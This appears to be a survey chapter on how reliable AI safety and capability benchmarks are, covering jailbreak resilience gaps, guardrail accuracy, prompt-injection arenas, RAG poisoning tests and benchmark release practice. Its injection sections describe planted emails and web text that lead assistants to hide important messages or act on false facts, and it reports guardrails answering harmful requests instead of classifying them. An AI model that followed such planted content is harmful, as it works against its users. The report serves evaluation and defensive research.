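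Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public test prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, on 12 models. They kept prompts that got an unsafe reply from at least two models, and favoured those that most of the models handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 264 prompts, 24 in each of the 11 categories, looking for short, clear requests that would be easy to rewrite. The team implemented 12 attacks from published research and other existing sources, but left one out of the results because the judges couldn't score it properly.

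Eight models received each request in its plain form and in adversarial rewrites. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for the rewrites, a difference of 7.57 percentage points called the "resilience gap". The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. It was negative for three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6), which means they gave a smaller share of unsafe replies to the rewrites than to the plain requests.

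A negative gap could mean that the model recognised the jailbreak and refused, that it didn't understand the rewritten request, or that the judges didn't understand its reply. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations using their results. Rewriting harmless requests in the same way would be a useful control. A model that fails to answer those is either confused by the rewriting or refusing because of it.

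MLCommons reported that all 39 models in its earlier tests did worse under attack than on its ordinary safety rating. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points in those tests and 7.57 in the new version. The new version has different models, prompts, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that models have become safer.

The average over attacks also understates what an attacker could do, because an attacker would choose the effective ones or try several on the same request. The most effective category produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while four others produced them between 12.0% and 14.9%.

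Each category's figure comes from only 24 plain requests put to eight models, which gives 192 replies, so the 1.56% for violent crime is three unsafe replies. The reviewers also chose the requests for particular qualities, so the percentages don't estimate how often models fail on violent crime requests in general.

The judges are a bigger problem. On replies that people had marked, they missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't have held across the benchmark, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies as unsafe, even if every reply had been safe, and they flagged only 18.65%. The hand-marked replies were presumably harder to judge than most, and the error rates on them can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. The judges may also have made more mistakes on attacked prompts than on plain ones, in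 which case their errors account for part of the resilience gap.

MLCommons grades models relative to a reference model, so errors that affect all of them equally cancel out. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may not, and plan to collect more human marks and build a new set of judges for the next version.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

Many companies add a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests before they reach the main one. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. A guardrail was correct if it blocked a harmful request or allowed a harmless one. Young also ran five of the guardrails on all the prompts with seven templates.

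| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Spread across seven templates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy was 63.2% with its own template, but ranged from 48.6% with a generic template to 69.3% with one from another guardrail. Young suggests that a guardrail whose accuracy varies little across templates may also handle new attacks well. The table doesn't support this, because Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied the least of the five but fell the most on new prompts. Testing a guardrail with different templates therefore can't replace testing it with new attacks.

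The fall from 91.0% to 33.8% may reflect overfitting, in which a model learns the public prompts, or their typical style, instead of learning to recognise harmful requests in general. It may also reflect the different share of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that allows almost everything will score much better on the public set, even if it was trained on neither.

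The different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets account for nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop in accuracy, from 51.1% on public prompts to 24.8% on new ones. If the model was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets, Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones. The same calculation barely changes the result for Qwen3Guard, which fell from about 91% to 30% on harmful prompts.

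Even that drop doesn't prove overfitting, because Young designed many of the new prompts to look like ordinary business or research questions, which may be harder for any guardrail. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guardrail can't check who is asking, and a reasonable person might allow the question.

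The change in ranking is more informative than the size of the drop in scores. Qwen3Guard led Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by 6 points on public prompts but trailed it by 13 on new ones. If the new prompts were just harder for every model, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same. Qwen3Guard's relative advantage on the public prompts could come from exposure to those prompts in training or from a narrower definition of harm.

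A better test of overfitting would use new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and difficulty. Different people could write them from the same instructions, and others could check whether they can tell the two sets apart. Guardrails that predate the public prompts should also score about the same on both sets if the two are equally hard. A small gap wouldn't rule out overfitting, because the new prompts might be easier.

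Young also found that two guardrails sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its replies, and some of the answers contained the harmful material it should have blocked. A tester who recorded these answers only as wrong classifications would miss a more serious failure.

### Searching for each model's boundary

A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful once models pass nearly all of it. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose searching for prompts that a given model passes about half the time. These reveal more about the model's ability than prompts it always passes or always fails.

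The researchers create candidate prompts by adding complications, such as a length limit or a role-play setting, to plain requests. They run each candidate 40 times on each of nine open-weight models and keep it if at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. They then use the Rasch model, as PromptEval does, but with a model's ability in place of a template's quality. This puts prompts and models on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing.

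A new model starts with prompts from this collection. If its ability falls outside the range of the original nine, a bandit search creates more suitable prompts for it. Whereas FormatSpread looks for the highest and lowest scores, this search gives each prompt a reward that is highest in the middle:

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the model's pass rate on that prompt. The nine original models then try the new prompts too, so that the prompts get a difficulty on the existing scale.

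The method tests whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, follow detailed instructions, and resist pressure to agree with a user who is wrong. The search usually found prompts close to the intended difficulty, and it gave stronger models harder ones (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97). It was less accurate for two models on harmful requests, with average predicted pass rates of 71% and 83% instead of the intended 50%.

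Measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests on comparable scales can reveal a trade-off that a test with only harmful requests would miss. After the search had added new prompts, Falcon-H1R-7B had an ability of 3.28 on harmful requests and −2.22 on harmless ones. For prompts that an average model in the original group would pass half the time, the Rasch formula gives Falcon a 96% chance of handling a harmful request correctly and a 10% chance of handling a harmless one correctly.

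The 40 tries per prompt also help account for repeated attempts, because they help distinguish prompts that rarely make the model fail from prompts that always do. A prompt that makes the model fail 1% of the time will usually produce no failures in 40 tries.

A high position on the scale shows that the model withstands many of these particular complications, but an attacker may know others, so the boundary is not the worst case. The Rasch model also assumes that a prompt's difficulty is the same for every model, and some attacks may work on only one. Adding a length limit also changes the task, so the method can't measure the effect of worst-case wording on an ordinary question. Language models write many of the prompts and judge many of the replies, and repeated attempts don't remove any bias they introduce.

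### Planted instructions and false facts

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an important deadline email as read and leaves it out of the summary. Some of the companies whose models were tested also sponsored the competition, but participants couldn't see which model they were attacking.

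Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors. If each model had received an equal share of the attempts, 0.5% would have meant about 100 successful attacks. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging.

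For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. They knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker often wouldn't, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because more skilled attackers might have succeeded more often.

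Planted text can do harm without giving instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) defines an attack as content planted to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. Suppose a user asks an agent to take a meeting time from the official calendar, and a planted comment on a web page gives a different time. The comment counts as an attack under this definition, even though it only makes a false claim.

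The benchmark has 90 cases in which the user's request specifies which source the agent should treat as authoritative. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but attacks on what the agent observed still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and attacks on its record of the current state 12.1%. Another defence, which restricts the agent's use of tools, only lowered the success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. Under attack, the agent mostly used the expected tools but with the wrong values. A test with only obvious instructions would have made the first defence look much more effective than it was.

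To test how a RAG system handles false facts, a tester can start with items that the model answers correctly when it has the right document. The tester then runs these items twice, once with an added document that gives a false answer and once with an added harmless document of the same length. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the false answer from the effect of the extra text. A closed-book run also helps by identifying the items that the model can answer without any documents, since a false document may be less likely to change those answers.

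These runs give the model the false document directly. In a real system, the attacker also has to get the document retrieved. As with accidental misinformation, the success rate then depends on how often the document reaches the model and how often the model acts on it.

*SearchInject* (2026) measures separately whether planted documents reach the model and whether the model follows their instructions. All 104 planted documents selected for this test appeared in the top five search results, and a filter reduced the number to 21. Neither of the two small models clearly followed the planted instructions even without the filter, so the test couldn't show that the filter prevented any harm.

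A model can also follow planted instructions and still do what the user asked. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often treating the planted instructions as a necessary part of the work. A tester who checked only whether the user's task was completed would miss these attacks.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack, once someone has checked it, proves that the system has a weakness. A failed attack shows much less, because it may have been out of date, the model may have failed to interpret it, the document may never have reached the model, or the scorer may have missed a success. The same prompt might also work on another attempt.

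*SearchInject* reports no clear successes in 104 cases but is cautious about what this shows. The usual calculation would put the true success rate below about 3%, but four cases in each test remained undecided. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble a random sample of those tried, and attackers have good reason to try something different.

Fixed sets are still useful for finding known weaknesses with little effort. A developer can run the same set after every update to see whether an old problem has returned, or run it with and without a new defence. Including matching harmless requests would show how much the defence worsens the system's responses to them. Fixed sets also let testers compare systems under the same conditions, though a high score does not show that a system is secure.

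Sets of attack prompts lose much of their value if developers train on them. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private, partly to prevent this and partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives authorised auditors access so that outsiders can check the results. Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 successful attacks from their competition into a fixed benchmark and plan to update it every quarter with attacks from new competitions.

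## What a benchmark release should say about configurations it did not test

No team can run its benchmark with every template, search system and attack, so every release leaves most configurations untested. The team can still disclose the configuration it used, limit its claims to what that configuration supports, and test some of the others.

Disclosure takes little time if the team kept its logs, and limiting a claim takes a few sentences, but testing costs money for every model and configuration. Doing one of these doesn't excuse a team from the others, since it could publish all its code and still claim, after a single run with one template, that one model "reasons better" than another.

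When a publication omits its test settings, careful readers can use less of it. For their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban tried to record each benchmark result with its dataset version and testing conditions, and each attack result with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a study didn't give these details, they left out the numerical result and kept only a narrower claim.

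### How much authors should test

One argument against requiring more tests is their cost. Combining twenty templates with the 36 retrieval set-ups counted earlier gives 720 configurations. On 1,000 items, that is 720,000 replies per model, which would cost $7,200 at one cent each or $720,000 at a dollar each, excluding adversarial tests. Another is that the results may not apply to next year's models, because sensitivity depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A strict rule would also favour rich laboratories and could stop small teams from publishing useful benchmarks.

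However, authors know their items better than anyone else. In *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from published medical cases, 239 physicians helped to check the questions. Anyone who wanted to reword those questions later would have to find qualified doctors again, whereas the authors could have asked the same reviewers to check a few variants. Authors' choices also spread to other benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from existing ones. Publishing a sweep of configurations can also save many users from running their own.

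LiveClin's budget suggests that cost is a weak objection to testing a few more configurations. The team estimates that each six-monthly update costs about $53,500, including $45,000 for checking the questions and $5,000 for running the models. Running every model again with a second template would add roughly 9% to that total. Cost is a much stronger objection for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, where one run can cost more than $17,000.

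The amount of testing should depend on what the authors claim. If they rank models whose scores differ by 2 points, they are assuming that the choice of prompt hardly matters, so they should test that assumption. If they are unable to, they can still publish the scores without claiming that the order means anything. They need much less testing to claim that every model is far below human performance.

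It also makes sense to divide the work.

| Who | What they are best placed to do |
|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Fix an official configuration, check a list of equivalent templates, and run a small sweep on a few models |
| Model developers | Run the official configuration, report any other separately, and state how many they tried |
| Users | Test the prompts, documents and tools they will actually use |

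Users may soon have more help with their share of the testing. NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August and accepted comments until October 6. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

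### The case for an official configuration

If every developer can choose a prompt, the one who tries the most prompts has an advantage. With ten equivalent prompts and a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer who publishes the best score gains about 4.6 points on average over one who picks a prompt at random, as in the earlier table of best-template leads. Against a rival with an equally good model who tries only one prompt, the developer who tries ten will report the higher score 10 times in 11, because each of the 11 scores is equally likely to be the highest. Neither developer has broken a rule, since each of the ten prompts is a reasonable choice.

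*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some providers could similarly select scores on the voting site Chatbot Arena, by testing several variants of a model privately before release and withholding the scores they didn't like. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

Those variants were different models rather than different prompts, so part of any gain could be real. Choosing the best variant is ordinary product development if the company then releases it. But even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have exceeded the average by about two standard deviations of the measurement error. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many variants the company tried.

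An official configuration removes the choice of prompt, but the official prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. Developers can also tune their models to it. For benchmarks that rank models, an official set of ten templates, with the mean as the score, would be better. Testers could keep the total number of calls the same by dividing them among the templates.

### What current guidance asks for

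Official guidance is still voluntary, and much of it is for people who run benchmarks rather than those who write them. NIST released its draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers setting objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and at third-party evaluators.

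The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, NAAIMES (2026), doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, interpret its results or test safeguards adversarially. For problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR. These limits are reasonable for a guide to running automated tests, but a benchmark author won't find much there on what an untested configuration means for a published claim. The guide and NIST's draft are also not fully independent. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft.

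In their checklist for authors, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much a required answer format affects performance, validating any automatic parsing of replies, and including input variations to which models are known to be sensitive. They also suggest letting models retry, which helps separate formatting failures from task failures.

Their review shows why this advice is needed. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring and 21.1% required structured replies such as JSON, so a change in how a model phrases its answer could easily affect the score. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that tested several prompts could be higher or lower than this, because the review's figure doesn't measure it. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better. Reviewers agreed only moderately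 when two of them read the same article (kappa 0.524).

*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) turns similar advice into a scoring system for question-and-answer benchmarks. It has 44 sub-criteria in eight groups, each scored from 1 to 5, and some closely match the duties of disclosure, limitation and testing.

| Duty | Low score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Prompts missing or only vaguely described | Every prompt published |
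| Limit claims | Conclusions about a model's maximum ability from a test without worked examples | The same test, with a clear warning that better prompting could raise the score (a medium score) |
| Test | One prompt per task | A systematic search such as FormatSpread (medium), or at least 50 varied prompts (high) |

To score highly on prompt robustness, authors also have to analyse how model rankings change between prompts. They have to report the distribution of scores, along with the maximum, the mean and the two other summaries that Mizrahi and colleagues proposed.

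Three people used MEQA to rate nine cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks scored well on reproducibility and comparability but badly on prompt robustness and on reliability, which includes repeated runs and error bars. Average scores across all sub-criteria ranged from 2.7 to 3.6. A benchmark with one fixed prompt can score well on comparability but badly on prompt robustness, because MEQA's comparability criteria include using the same prompts for every model.

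MEQA's threshold of 50 prompts is hard to justify because it counts rewordings and requests for step-by-step reasoning towards the same total, although a request to reason changes the task. Users would learn more from ten carefully checked templates of one kind. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the benchmarks, and found that it could give inflated scores when a benchmark's paper had a positive tone. Automating such ratings could therefore reward confident writing instead of actual testing.

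### Two releases that tested some variants

AutumnBench shows how a few extra prompts can support one conclusion and weaken another. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, with 129 problems set in 43 small grid worlds. A player first explores a world without a goal, then has to predict hidden parts of it, notice a rule change, or reach a target. The team tested three of its models with four prompts on 24 of the problems.

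| Prompt | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| More explicit instructions | 16.1% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Instructions refined with Claude's prompt-improvement tool | 6.3% | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| Worked examples from the human tutorial | 14.2% | 16.7% | 22.1% |

Each model scored highest with at least one prompt. Claude's scores varied most, by almost 20 points, and it did worst with the prompt that its own maker's tool had refined. Chance could explain much of this, because each model attempted each problem only once and there were so few problems that the standard errors are between 4 and 9 points. Still, the results don't support the order of the leading models on the full benchmark, where o3 scored 27.5% and Claude 25.6%.

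The human score on the full benchmark was 90.2%. This is generous to humans because the researchers took the 80th-percentile score from 20 people's attempts at each problem, while the models got one attempt. But no model came close to the human score with any prompt.

Warrier and colleagues describe the differences between prompts as modest and suggest that ability, rather than prompt engineering, determines performance. That is fair when comparing models with humans, but not when comparing models with each other. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that scores are sensitive to the prompt, that the gap between humans and models stays large, and that future evaluations should report several prompts with variance bars. Readers can therefore rely more safely on the comparison with humans than on the comparison between models.

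Because the team kept an official prompt, it could later test Claude Opus 4.6 with the same prompts and procedure and compare its score of 39.9% directly with o3's 27.5%.

LiveClin is a good example of disclosure. The paper gives the prompt structure, the temperature policy and the order in which the scorer looks for an answer: a letter in a specified box, then a phrase such as "The correct answer is", then a single letter at the end. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers all of the case's several questions correctly.

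Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark three times with the same settings, and most scores moved by no more than 0.2 points. They state that these variations didn't affect the ranking, but in their figures the top two models changed places. o3 led GPT-5 by 35.7% to 35.5% in the first run and trailed it by 35.2% to 35.4% in the second. With 1,407 cases, the standard error of each score from the choice of cases alone is about 1.3 points, so the difference was too small to matter in any run.

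They also compared prompts with no worked examples, one example and three examples. Scores changed by 0.8 points or less for six of the nine models in their table, and the ranking of all nine stayed the same throughout. The three medical models lost 2.1 to 3.5 points with three examples, perhaps because the prompts were longer than those they had mostly seen in training. HuatuoGPT-V-7B lost more than a third of its score, falling from 9.2% to 5.7%. GPT-5's lead over InternVL 3.5 shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2.

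In LiveClin's trials, adding up to three examples to the prompt didn't change the order of the nine models tested. The trials didn't vary the prompt's wording or layout, so LiveClin goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that the differences between models mainly reflect real ability rather than the prompt configuration.

### A release checklist

Most of the following costs nothing to publish if the team plans for it before the first run.

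| Part of the release | What to include |
|---|---|
| Templates | The exact text, with system instructions, worked examples and spacing, as files rather than screenshots |
| Scorer | The code, or the judge's exact version and prompt, plus the share of replies it couldn't parse |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and number of runs for each model |
| Harness | Name and version, tools, and how it handles memory and long conversations |
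| Item-level outputs | Every reply and its mark, labelled by model, item and template |
| Prompt sweep | Results from a small sweep, or the reason for not running one |
| Retrieval status | Closed-book, fixed documents or live search, and whether the answers are online |
| Adversarial status | Untested, or tested with a stated goal, level of access, number of attempts and scorer |
| Comparability rule | Which changes keep a score comparable with the official ones |

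A small sweep could run three models with five templates on the same 200 items, then repeat one template to measure chance variation. That takes 3,600 replies, or $36 at one cent each. The three models should include a strong one, a weak one and one from a different company, since a sweep of three similar models could miss formats that cause problems for other models.

Item-level outputs let other people compare models question by question, try another scorer and find mistakes. LiveClin's paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-72B 18.6% in its table of repeated runs and 17.2% in its table of worked examples, for what should be the same test. The repeated-run table lists 17.2% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so someone may have swapped the two models' labels. Anyone with the saved replies could find out in minutes.

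Publishing replies can also expose future models to the questions and answers. Authors who want to keep items private can publish the marks under anonymous item numbers and give the full replies to auditors. AutumnBench keeps some problems private and publishes the rest.

Authors often leave out the comparability rule, although users need it whenever they find two scores for the same benchmark. It can be short:

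- **Official:** the published configuration with no changes. These scores can go on the leaderboard.
- **Equivalent:** any template on the authors' checked list, with everything else unchanged. A score from one of these is comparable within the error that the sweep measured.
- **Different:** any change to the tools, memory, documents, reasoning effort, number of attempts or scorer. These scores need their own table.

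Under this rule, ARC Prize's results from its two harnesses belong in separate tables. A new scorer is a special case because the authors can apply it to all the saved replies and update every score at once.

### Writing a limitation that readers can use

Many papers end with a sentence such as "robustness to prompts, retrieval and attacks is left for future work". It is true of almost any benchmark, and it doesn't help a reader decide which results to trust. Here is an invented statement for a closed-book chemistry benchmark:

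> We tested 12 models on all 1,000 questions with one template, at temperature 0, without worked examples or documents. We also ran three of the models with ten templates on the same 200 questions. The gap between any two of the three had a standard deviation of about 3 points across templates, so our results do not show which of two models is better when their scores differ by less than 6 points. Many of the answers are in public textbooks. A model with a search tool could therefore score much higher, and its score would partly measure search and reading. Our results do not support any ranking of models that use retrieval. We tried no attacks, so a high score is not evidence that a model will answer correctly when someone is trying to mislead it. The best model scored 68%, compared with 91% for human experts. No template raised any of the three models' scores by more than 8 points, so we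 expect the experts' lead to hold for similar templates.

A reader comparing two models that scored 64% and 61% now knows to run another test, and a reader who wants to add a search tool knows that the ranking may not apply. The statement's weak point is that it extends a result from three models to the other nine. Naming the three would help readers judge whether that is reasonable.

The main claims have to be consistent with the stated limitations. Many readers will never reach the limitations, so if the abstract claims that a model "leads the field in chemistry" because of a 2-point gap, they will see only that claim. The simplest fix is to include the configuration in the claim, as in "with our template and no documents, model A scored 2 points higher than model B".

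### When a user's configuration is untested

Suppose a company is choosing between two models. Model A scored 78% on a relevant benchmark and model B scored 75%. The benchmark tested both models closed-book, with one prompt template. The company plans to use its own prompt.

The easiest check is to compare the 3-point lead with known prompt effects. The benchmark's own sweep is the best source, followed by sweeps of similar models on similar tasks. If a paper gives only the spread, the user can convert it to a rough standard deviation by dividing by 2.3 for five templates, 3.1 for ten or 3.7 for twenty. A spread of 9 points over ten templates implies a standard deviation of about 3. If templates affect the two models independently, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 × √2). A new prompt could easily erase a 3-point lead, but probably not a lead of more than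 about 8 points.

The company needs a pilot if the lead is too small or if it will also change the documents or tools. Both models should answer the same items with the prompt, documents, harness and length limits the company plans to use. Real tasks from the company's work are better than benchmark questions, provided someone can write reliable answers for them.

In one such pilot with 200 items, A alone might be right on 24 and B alone on 14. A leads by 5 points, but the standard error is about 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 11 points. The company can estimate how many items it needs from

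n ≈ 8d / g²

where d is the share of items on which exactly one model is right and g is the smallest gap that would affect the decision. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Here d is 0.19, so detecting a 5-point gap takes about 600 items, while 200 are enough for a gap of about 9 points. If a smaller difference wouldn't affect the decision, the company can stop there and choose on price or speed.

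Someone should also read the 38 replies marked wrong when the other model was right. It doesn't take long, and it will show whether one model is losing marks because the scorer can't parse its answers.

Whether a published result carries over depends on the kind of claim and on what has changed.

| Published result | What the user changes | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A leads B by 20 points | The wording or layout of the template | Probably, unless sweeps show very large prompt effects |
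| A leads B by 2 points | The wording or layout of the template | No |
| A scores 85% closed-book | Adds retrieved documents | No, the score could rise or fall |
| A leads B with one retriever | The retriever or the documents | Only if a pilot confirms it |
| A gives few unsafe replies to plain requests | Exposes the system to attackers | No |
| An attack succeeds against A | The template or the harness | Assume that the weakness remains until a new test shows otherwise |

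A change of retriever calls for a pilot because, as in the BrowseComp-Plus results, models don't benefit equally from a better one.

A small pilot can't show that a system is safe from attack. A company whose system reads outside emails or web pages needs a separate adversarial test of the whole system, with a stated number of attempts. For the ordinary tasks, the company can save the pilot's items, prompts and replies, then rerun the comparison whenever a provider updates a model or the harness changes.
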